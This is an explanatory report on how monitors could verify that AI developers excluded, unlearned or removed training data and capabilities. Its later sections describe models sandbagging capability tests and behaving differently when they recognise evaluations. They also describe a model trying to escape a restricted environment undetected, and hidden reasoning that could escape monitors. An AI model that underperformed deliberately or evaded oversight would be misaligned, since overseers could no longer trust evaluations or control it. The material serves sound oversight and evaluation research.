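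Testing a whole collection at once is more promising. Suppose the scores of training passages are higher than those of unseen ones by only a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. For one passage this is useless. But if the monitor compares 2,000 suspect passages with 2,000 that the developer certainly never had, the difference between the averages is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2000/2} \approx 3.2$$

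standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Maini, Jia and colleagues used this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) and correctly separated training data from unused data in the Pythia models' corpus, without false positives.

Finding the unused passages is difficult because they have to match the suspect ones in every other way, or the test will repeat the mistake with the Wikipedia articles. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is usually impossible after the fact, so nobody can know the true rate of false positives. Before publication, however, a publisher can create several random versions of a sentence and print only one. If a model predicts the printed version better than the others, the only explanation other than training on it is chance, and the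 publisher can calculate the probability of that.

Reproducing long passages word for word is also strong evidence that a model was trained on them. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but they got only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1. A model could hardly produce a whole book by luck, although the output does not reveal whether the developer used a pirated copy. The GPT-4.1 result does not mean that OpenAI excluded the book. Membership inference in general can expose a false claim of exclusion but does little to confirm a true one.

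### Tying a training record to the weights

To confirm that a model trained on one corpus and nothing else, a monitor needs a link between the corpus and the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), building on earlier work that used saved copies of the weights as evidence of training. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer and the monitor agree on a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then cannot start from a model that has already learned from the textbooks.
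2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. It also records the exact data and settings used between checkpoints.
3. It sends the monitor hashes of the checkpoints and data as it goes, so it cannot rewrite the record later.
4. Afterwards, the monitor picks some intervals at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training on the recorded data. The result should match the next checkpoint.
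5. The monitor compares the hash of the last checkpoint with that of the model in use, and searches the recorded data for the textbooks.

This would resolve most of the doubts about Midjourney's storage locations or Google's unused datasets. If the developer had trained on the textbooks in one interval but left them out of the record, repeating that interval using the record would produce different weights.

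But the monitor catches a false interval only if it chooses to repeat that interval. If training has 1,000 intervals and the monitor repeats 20, it has a 2% chance of catching a single false one, and the check already takes about 2% of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes less compute and can cover every interval. Models do slightly better on data they have just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. A monitor can measure whether each checkpoint shows the expected advantage on the data recorded as used just before it.

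In tests on small language models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the method exposed several types of false training record. It is better at detecting data that the developer listed but did not use than at detecting a small amount of extra data that the developer used secretly. This limits its value for verifying compliance with training restrictions, which are mostly about secretly used data.

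Repeated training also rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computer chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow with each step. A monitor who tolerates these differences gives the developer some room to cheat. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove them by recording how the first machine rounded certain numbers. The method produced identical weights on different types of chip, again with small models.

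Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the developer prove mathematically that it followed the stated procedure without revealing the data, the weights or anything else to the monitor. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents one for neural networks. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million weights. A fairly small language model has 800 times as many weights and trains for many thousands of steps.

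As of late 2026, no leading developer appears to have let an outsider verify a whole training run by any of these methods. Rerunning randomly chosen intervals of training is the most practical, since developers already save checkpoints to recover from hardware failures. But a monitor who arrives after training cannot reconstruct the link between the data and the model if the developer has deleted most of the checkpoints and never sent anyone their hashes.

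### Data that other models wrote

An auditor can miss something even in a complete and honest training record. For example, a search for textbook passages would not flag practice questions that the old model wrote for the new one.

A model can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

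The explanation lies in how training adjusts weights. Say the teacher model's weights differ from the original weights by a small amount Δ. The student starts from the original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's output on some text. If *J* describes how the output changes as each weight changes, one training step with step size η moves the student's weights by approximately

$$\eta J^{\top} J \Delta.$$

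The overlap between this movement and Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about.

The effect depends on the two models having started from the same weights, or nearly the same. When Cloud and colleagues used unrelated models, it mostly disappeared. A model trained from fresh random weights is therefore fairly safe from it, though it can still learn medicine from practice questions. The experiments transferred preferences and tendencies, but did not show that number sequences could carry the contents of a textbook, which seems much less likely.

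A monitor therefore cannot clear generated data just by reading it, and must also find out which model generated the data and what that model was trained on. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used generated data, and the European template also covers the models that generated it. Neither requires developers to disclose the full chain of models behind the data. Even an honest developer could not trace that chain, because ordinary web pages now contain a great deal of text written by unidentified models.

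## Testing whether a model has forgotten specific data

Searching the training data is little help once a developer admits that its model trained on the prohibited material. Suppose the developer in the medical textbook case concedes that its model learned from the pirated books, but says it has since removed their influence through machine unlearning. Researchers have defined this claim precisely, but testing it is much harder, mainly because there is usually no comparison model that never saw the books.

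### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two training runs on the same text end with different weights because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Definitions of unlearning therefore concern distributions, meaning how likely a procedure is to produce each possible model.

Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to forget and *D* \ *F* the rest. *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*D*) is a model trained on everything. *U* is the unlearning procedure, which alters that model. Unlearning is exact if

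$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

where the *d* above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. Retraining from scratch without *F* meets this definition automatically. Because that is expensive, most research concerns approximate unlearning, which only has to come close, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, explain in their survey of verification methods.

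A common definition of "close" borrows from privacy research. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a version of it. Write *M<sub>U</sub>* for the altered model and *M<sub>R</sub>* for a model from a reference procedure that never uses *F*, such as retraining. For every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M_U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_R \in S] + \delta,$$

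and the same must hold with *M<sub>U</sub>* and *M<sub>R</sub>* swapped. One useful choice of *S* is all the models that some test would flag as having learned from the books. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times likelier the test is to flag an altered model than a retrained one, and delta (δ) is a small extra probability on top of that limit. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

If the test flags 1% of retrained models and δ is zero, it can flag at most 1.1% of altered models at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 5, the calculated limit is 148%, which has no effect because it exceeds 100%.

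### Why one set of weights cannot settle the claim

The definitions of forgetting describe what a procedure would produce over many runs, but a monitor normally has only one altered model. One model cannot establish whether the procedure meets those definitions, just as one roll of a die cannot establish whether the die is fair.

More samples would not fully solve the problem. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that different data can produce the same weights. For example, a toy model might have one weight, which training sets to the average of the data. Training on 2 and 4 gives a weight of 3, and so does training on 1 and 5. If the owner of the 4 asks the developer to forget it, nobody can tell from the weight whether a 4 was ever in the data.

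Real networks are more complicated, but each training step still averages over a batch of records. Thudi and colleagues proved that with large enough batches, two different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. They compared the model to a castle built from friends' Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick was used.

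If forgetting is defined only by the model's weights, a developer could therefore leave its model untouched and correctly say that training without the data might have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor can check only whether the developer used a particular procedure. The monitor then needs evidence that the procedure removes the influence of data, and separate evidence that the developer ran it on this model.

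Thudi and colleagues also doubted training records. They argued that a developer could rewrite a record to list other data, and they used other data to reproduce individual training steps very closely on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In response, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest reruns differ from one another in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Existing forgeries left errors that were often several orders of magnitude larger than those differences, so a monitor who reran the steps could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that data able to stand in for the original are extremely rare unless someone engineers them. This offers only limited reassurance, because a dishonest developer would engineer them.

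The argument about weights seems right, but training records look more useful in practice than Thudi and colleagues suggested, as long as the monitor reruns parts of the recorded training. If the developer retrains the model, the monitor should also choose the new random seed so that the developer cannot pass off old checkpoints as new.

### Testing the procedure

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested unlearning procedures by running them many times. In each run, they randomly chose some batches of data, trained a model on these and the rest of the data, and then applied the unlearning procedure to the chosen batches. A program then guessed from the altered model which batches the model had been trained on. After perfect unlearning, the program would be right about half the time. The more the program beat that rate, the higher the minimum ε the researchers could prove for the procedure.

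On a small image classifier, two methods with mathematical guarantees scored very low, where lower is better. Common methods without guarantees did badly. Training the model to do worse on the unwanted data scored 79.5, and continuing to train it on the remaining data scored 81.5. The worst score, 142.5, came from a method that also has a proof, but the proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped error surface, which neural networks do not have. A developer could sincerely cite such a guarantee to a monitor who did not check the assumption.

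High scores are more informative than low ones. One method scored about zero even when the researchers set its promised ε to 100,000, so the test may have been too weak to find anything. The method that scored 79.5 on images scored only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of how the method will do on another. Auditing each method without a guarantee took 60 rounds of training and unlearning. A monitor would have enough computing power to do that for a small copy of a language model, but not for a large one.

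### What each test needs

| Test | What the monitor needs | Preparation before training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | Answers from the altered model, and for some tests from the original | None |
| Planted markers | Answers from the altered model | Someone must put markers in the data |
| Inspecting internal representations | Both models, on a computer the monitor trusts | None, but the developer must keep the original |
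| Rerunning the procedure or checking a proof | Records of each step, or a proof that the developer computes | Needed to cover training, but not to cover the unlearning step alone |

Methods that compare outputs include membership inference and tests of how a model's answers change after unlearning. In *TAPE*, Wang, Liu and Tian (2025) gave the same inputs to a model before and after unlearning, then trained another program to reconstruct the removed records from the differences between the outputs. A more accurate reconstruction suggests that the unlearning removed more information. They tested this on small image classifiers.

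A model can pass one output test of unlearning and fail another, as happened in a case that Xue and colleagues cite. A developer could therefore report only the test its model passed. The monitor should choose the tests, and preferably not tell the developer which ones.

Who computes the result also matters. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposed a score that the developer calculates from the original and altered models, to give users evidence of deletion. None of 11 existing methods scored well while also forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities and hiding which data had been removed. The paper's remedy trains some models directly to get a high score, and the finished system still depends on the original model. The score may have other uses, but it would not satisfy an order to remove the books' influence.

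A planted marker is an unusual pattern that a data owner adds to some records before training. If the model still responds to the pattern after unlearning, the unlearning has failed. A publisher could use the randomly varied sentences that help to detect training as markers. But a model can stop responding to the markers before it forgets the rest of the data. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues found that the response to markers fell to 0% while accuracy on the genuine records was still around 80%. The model was about as accurate on digits it had never seen, so the 80% figure does not prove that it remembered those records, but the experiment does show that losing a marker is poor evidence about whether the model has forgotten anything else.

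Cryptographic proofs can verify the unlearning procedure, as Thudi and colleagues wanted. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that someone applied an agreed unlearning operation to a particular model. The proof does not show whether the operation works. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead builds on proofs of training and adds defences against forged records. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models.

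### Looking inside the model

A model can pass tests of its outputs while retaining the knowledge it was supposed to forget. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found that three such tests accepted about 97% of the deceptive submissions the researchers built. It proposes checking internal representations instead, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer.

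Their verifier runs the same images through the original and altered models and measures four changes:

- which units respond most strongly to an image;
- how far the image's representation moves;
- whether the images with the most similar representations are still the same ones;
- whether the image still sits close to others with its label.

Almost any update to the model changes these four measures a little, so the verifier compares the images to be forgotten with similar images that the model was supposed to keep. It accepts that the model has forgotten the images if the two groups differ by more than chance would produce on at least two of the four measures.

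The main experiments used ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on three image collections: two of everyday objects and animals, and one of faces. Some requests covered a whole class, such as every picture of one person, while others covered individual images.

| Result | Whole class | Individual images |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine unlearning accepted | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| Deceptive submissions rejected | 99.5% | 99.8% |
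| Accepted when the developer carried out 25% of the request | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Accepted when the developer carried out 75% of the request | 84.2% | 64.7% |

If the rates in the bottom row held for the medical textbooks, a developer that removed the influence of 3,750 books and left the other 1,250 alone would pass nearly two-thirds of the time.

Zhou and colleagues counted unlearning as "genuine" if the researchers had run a recognised method, including several approximate ones, whether or not the result matched a retrained model. The verifier usually rejected models that had forgotten the wrong images and models that had simply trained further on the right ones. A pass is therefore good evidence that something substantial happened to the right records, but it does not establish that their influence is gone.

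The verifier also needs the original model, which a deletion order might require the developer to destroy. The method assumes that the representations the computer reports are genuine, and it does not check that customers get the model the monitor examined. Zhou and colleagues left language models to future work. In their main tests of individual images, the deletion request covered 10% of the images. The pirated books are only 0.02% of the developer's training text, so they would probably leave a much fainter trace.

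### The missing reference model

Many output tests compare records the model was meant to forget with records it never saw. A test that cannot tell the two groups apart scores 0.5, which researchers often take as a sign of forgetting. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested this assumption on two small language models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion weights.

Researchers first gave each of two models extra training on 1,000 records. They then went back to each starting model and repeated the extra training without 200 of those records. The retrained models had not used the 200 records in their extra training, so they should have scored about 0.5. They did when the records were scientific papers, but with passages from books one scored 0.122 and the other 0.257, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

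The comparison group caused the problem, at least in the case that Gulati and Wunder investigated. The 200 passages came from books that were probably in the starting model's original training data, while the comparison passages came from books that probably were not. When Gulati and Wunder took the comparison passages from the first group of books, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They discovered the problem only because they had the retrained model.

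The researchers then tested three approximate unlearning methods on one of the two models, using scientific papers as the data. They required the altered model to have a membership score near 0.5, to change mainly on the forgotten records and to keep its general ability. No version of any method met all three conditions. Some models met the first only because unlearning had badly damaged them, which is a good reason never to accept a membership score alone.

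This check works for a short round of extra training but cannot be run when the data were part of a large, unknown collection used to train the original model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of unlearning that depend on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

Suppose the altered textbook model still completes 2% of the test passages word for word. A model retrained without the books might also complete 2%, because journal articles and lecture notes quote the same passages. The unlearning has worked if the retrained model would match that rate, but has failed if the retrained model would complete only 0.1%. The monitor cannot tell which is true without the retrained model or a good substitute for it.

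A rough calculation gives the cost of making one. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For 8 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 333,000 hours, or roughly $700,000 at $2 an hour. A model with 100 times as many weights would cost about $70 million on the same text. Staff and later stages of training would add to both figures.

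Retraining the smaller model would cost far less than a typical monitorship. But as Gulati and Wunder noted, a developer that can afford to retrain can simply use the retrained model. A monitor is therefore most likely to lack a retrained model to compare against when one is needed, because retraining costs too much. The monitor could instead have the developer train much smaller models with and without the books, and use them to check the test and the unlearning method, though the results might not carry over to the large model.

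### Planning for deletion before training

A developer could make later deletions easier to audit. Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, do this by adding small matrices, which they call passports, to an image classifier. The weights of an adapted layer become

$$W_0 + B\,C_k\,A.$$

*W*<sub>0</sub> contains the original weights, *A* and *B* are matrices that all the settings share, and *C<sub>k</sub>* is the passport for one setting, such as "forget all the cats". During training, the model learns to behave as required under each passport. To make the model forget the cats later, the developer switches passports without further training. An authority that holds private copies of *A* and *B* can work out from the released weights which passport is active.

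This suits an overseer much better than Zhou and colleagues' verifier in one respect, because the authority can check a specific setting without comparing two versions of the model. But someone has to decide before training what the model may need to forget. And although the audit confirms which setting is active, it doesn't confirm that the model matches one that never saw the data. Hendrix and colleagues tested the system only on small image collections.

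An older design, SISA, gives a stronger result. As Xue and colleagues describe it, the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To remove some of the data, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which achieves exact unlearning with a fraction of the computation needed to retrain everything. If all 5,000 textbooks were in one of 20 parts, a monitor would have to follow about a twentieth of the original training. But the combined model usually performs worse than one trained on all the data together, so a leading developer is unlikely to choose this design unless ordered to.

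### What a monitor could sign

Suppose the developer has altered its model and asks the monitor to certify that the books' influence is gone. A monitor who can only send the model questions could not certify that, or that other customers were using the same model. The monitor could sign a statement about the tests, such as "In 200,000 attempts between 1 and 14 May, the model did not reproduce 50 consecutive words from any of the 5,000 books," or report a failure if the model recited long passages. Either finding would be more useful alongside results for similar textbooks that the developer never had. If the pirate site's copy happened to contain a scanning error found nowhere else, the error could serve in place of a planted marker, since a model that repeated it probably did not learn the passage from a lawful copy.

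With the weights of both models, the monitor could run the tests on a separate computer and record the hash of the file tested. This would prevent the developer from changing the answers before they reach the monitor. The monitor could also check whether a little further training brings the passages back, and could compare the models' internal representations once researchers have a method that works on language models. The signed statement would still cover only test results, but it could add that this exact file passed these tests and that its responses differ from the original model's on the pirated books but not on similar books.

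With full training records, the monitor could certify that the developer applied a particular unlearning method to the model, using all 5,000 books. Unlearning usually takes far less computing than training, so the monitor could repeat the whole process from the original weights and confirm that it produces the model now in use. To certify that the books' influence has been removed, the monitor would also need evidence that the method works on models of this kind. Gulati and Wunder's tests of three approximate methods do not provide that evidence.

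If the developer retrained from scratch instead, the monitor could sign a much stronger statement: "The developer trained this model from a random seed that I chose. I searched the recorded training data and found no match for the books. I repeated 20 of the 1,000 training intervals and got the recorded results." This is a claim that the books were excluded from training, so it does not depend on a theory of what forgetting looks like. It would still not rule out a false record in the other 980 intervals, or practice questions written by the old model.

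## Testing whether a model has lost a capability

A monitor who could certify that a developer had retrained its model without the 5,000 pirated textbooks still wouldn't know whether the new model can recommend a drug dose. If the court has prohibited that capability, someone has to test for it. This is easier in one way than checking influence removal, because the monitor doesn't need a comparison model that never saw the books. But the monitor has to establish that the model cannot recommend a dose, and tests can only show that it didn't do so on the occasions tested.

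### Working out what the training data left out

A model can often do things that no document in its training data explained. Suppose the developer deleted every table of children's doses but kept a leaflet that gives the dose of one drug as 10 milligrams per kilogram. If a user says that a child weighs 20 kilograms, the model can multiply the two numbers to get the dose of 200 milligrams.

Models can also piece together facts from scattered hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained language models on the distances between well-known cities and one city labeled only with a code. Afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so a developer today should expect to need to remove more than the forbidden facts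 themselves.

Many AI products can also search the web. A model that can't give a dose from its training could still look one up, so the court's order should specify whether it covers the model alone or the whole product.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

If the monitor asks the model for a dose 300 times and never gets a correct one, the monitor can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate is below about 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for drawing random records from a training corpus. But a rate just under 1% is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users, because someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

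The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the monitor had ten ideas for getting a dose and reworded each one 30 times, the rewordings of one idea might all succeed or fail together. The monitor would then effectively have only ten trials, and ten failures only put the rate below about 26%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of trial the monitor ran. If all 300 questions were in English and came from lawyers, they provide almost no evidence of what a pharmacist could get by asking in Portuguese. There is no list of all possible ways to ask, so a monitor can't sample them at random as it can the records in a corpus.

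Even professional testers can fail to find the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide an upper bound and that it would need to develop harder ones. A monitor checking for a lost capability hopes to see the model fail, but should still include tasks hard enough to distinguish a model that has lost the capability from one that is only clumsy at it.

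### Blocked, suppressed or never learned

A model can fail to give a dose for different reasons, the simplest being that something blocks the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted customers can use Mythos with looser ones. A monitor who tested only Fable could record hundreds of failures on tasks that the same model performs as Mythos. Blocking answers may be all that a health regulator wants, but it doesn't remove the capability.

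The developer could instead suppress the capability by training the finished model further until the capability no longer appears, or filter the training data beforehand so that the model has much less chance to learn it. The most thorough comparison of the two methods is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The capability they wanted to prevent was knowledge of biology that could be a step towards making biological weapons.

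Their filter used a list of key terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strict version discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version, used only in the final stage, had a small language model select which of these documents to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

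The standard test of what the models still knew has four answers per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. A monitor who used the original test could have mistaken skill at multiple-choice tests for knowledge the model was not supposed to have.

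The comparison method for suppression, called circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal representations when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

| Test | Filtered before training | Suppressed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Knew less than the unfiltered model | Did slightly worse still |
| Questions without visible options | About the level of guessing | Slightly better than the filtered models |
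| After further training on the subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Recovered far sooner |
| After further training on unrelated text | No change | Recovered quickly |
| With the answer supplied in the prompt | Could use it | Mostly failed to use it |

The two approaches look about equally good on ordinary questions, so a monitor who only asked questions could not have told them apart. The last row shows a clear weakness in filtering, since a model that never learned a subject can still read about it. Combining the two approaches helped, but no model withstood further training and a supplied answer together.

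O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the subject, which did not help. The false documents often raised their filtered models' scores, probably by making them better at guessing in this kind of test.

### How quickly suppressed knowledge comes back

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods of suppressing a capability. They quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training usually leaves a capability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around it. A little more training can then remove the wrapper. This can happen by accident, since training on ordinary encyclopedia text brought back much of what circuit breaking had hidden.

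A developer could suppress its model's knowledge of doses in good faith, pass the monitor's test in March, and restore the knowledge in April by training the model to write better emails. A pass would therefore apply only to the exact weights the monitor tested.

The filtered models resisted learning the forbidden subject through about 300 million tokens of training on it. That was a longer attempt than in any of the earlier studies the researchers compared, but it used only about 0.06% as much text as the models' original training. A developer with a large budget could train on much more, and any model can learn the subject from scratch with enough text and training.

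A monitor who has the weights can use this difference in speed. If a small amount of further training brings back accurate doses, the model had probably kept the knowledge. The monitor needs a control, though, because training on medical text also teaches medicine to a model that never knew any. A small model trained on filtered data could show roughly how fast a model learns the material for the first time.

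The results come from models that were weak by the standards of their own time, and they measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of being able to do something dangerous. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested the effect of size by filtering medical content out of the training data for models of different sizes, removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. Filtering worked better as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less computation. The trend is encouraging, though these models were still much smaller than leading ones.

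Filtering also suits a monitor because someone can search the training data for evidence of it. But it has to happen before training, so applying it to an existing model means retraining. Developers have also disclosed little about it. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had published precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

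### When the model recognises the test

Like Volkswagen's software, a model could detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, or the behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, AISI found that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. (The monitors are mostly other AI programs.) Some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

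In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure counts how often the model considered the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or changed its behaviour as a result. Without a matching figure for ordinary use, it also doesn't establish that the model can tell tests from ordinary use, because a model that considered the question equally often in both would score just as high.

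The 96% figure also did not measure hidden ability, because AISI's alignment evaluations examine what a model is inclined to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute gave four earlier models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The institute separately examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use. An alignment evaluation can be misled by a model that behaves well because it suspects a test, whereas the concern in a capability test is that the model performs badly for that reason. The 96% figure is only indirect evidence about this second problem.

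In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 had been 32%. But according to the post, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, and a monitor would need to know both.

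Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let *q* be the chance that a model recognises the whole test and hides its ability throughout. If it can otherwise give a dose in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it fails all *n* trials is

$$q + (1-q)(1-p)^n.$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of questions and hides nothing would fail 300 in a row about once in five million 300-question tests. But if there is a 20% chance (*q*) that the model hides the capability on every question, it would fail all 300 at least one time in five. The monitor can't lower that chance below 20% by asking more questions of the same kind, even 3,000 of them.

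Successes are not affected in the same way, because a model that repeatedly gives correct doses has the capability, whatever it believed about the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes a related recommendation that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the setting was simulated. A capability test, like membership inference, is therefore much better at catching a false claim than at confirming a true one.

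Some sandbagging is easy to detect. On 400 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random should get about 100 right, give or take 9. If it gets only 60, it can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 100.

The monitor could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, looking for signs that the model is holding back, but this check is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably also fail a question deliberately without revealing it in its written reasoning.

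Capability tests need to count refusals separately from failed attempts. In one of AISI's experiments, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs to try to get out of a restricted computing environment without setting off an alarm. It succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, or about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the relevant one for capability, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task. A developer that wanted its model to look incapable would prefer to report the 16% figure.

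Methods for detecting sandbagging are not yet good enough to support a sworn finding. In a study of ten such methods that AISI published in December 2025, one team secretly trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. The most promising method was to give the models a little more training on correct answers, but this sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a monitor who relied on it could wrongly accuse a developer.

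Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model may recognize that it is being tested, sometimes without showing this in its written reasoning. The argument is convincing, though Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from such access. Developers also take the problem seriously. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers simulated deployment as well as fixed tests. A monitor could also simulate deployment by hiding questions about doses among ordinary customer requests.

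### Britain's authorised testers

Testing for a prohibited capability can itself be a crime. In Britain it is an offence to make or possess an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one. Anyone who tested an image generator and got it to produce such an image risked prosecution. Developers therefore had good reason not to test for it directly, and the authorities mostly dealt with images after someone had made and shared them.

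In November 2025 the British government proposed a way round this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise organisations to test whether AI models can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without a person's consent. The government planned to work out safeguards with a group of experts, including ways to keep illegal images from leaking and protect the testers' wellbeing.

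The scheme covers only authorised testers, so a researcher or a court's monitor without authorisation would still face the ordinary criminal law, however good their reasons. The possible testers the government named are AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. A developer testing its own model has an interest in the result. The foundation is more independent of any one developer, though it gets much of its money from technology companies' membership fees.

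The proposal allowed testing but did not require it. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but argued that testing should be mandatory for developers. If testing is voluntary, the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass.

A pass would mean that authorised testers had tried and failed to get prohibited images from a particular version of a model with particular safeguards switched on. That would be far better evidence than anyone could lawfully gather before, but it would not prove that the model lacks the capability. An image generator can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. If the developer has published the weights, a pass means even less, since anyone can remove the safeguards or train the model further. Testers would learn more about such a model by examining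 it without its safeguards, which they could do only if their authorisation covered it.

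## A monitorship designed for a training restriction

No court appears to have ordered a developer to remove pirated medical books from a model, but such an order is plausible. Textbook authors have sued Meta, accusing it of training its Llama model on their books without permission, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*.

Suppose a court makes such an order. The developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on the 5,000 books. It must delete the files and make the model unable to recommend drug doses. To deal with what the model learned from the books, the developer may either retrain it without them or use unlearning. The monitor therefore has to check file deletion, capability removal, and either training exclusion or influence removal.

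Another court might require less monitoring. In the Anthropic case, the judge faulted only the library of more than 7 million pirated books described in Claims Journal (2025), so a monitor would only have had to check files.

### Preserving records before deletion

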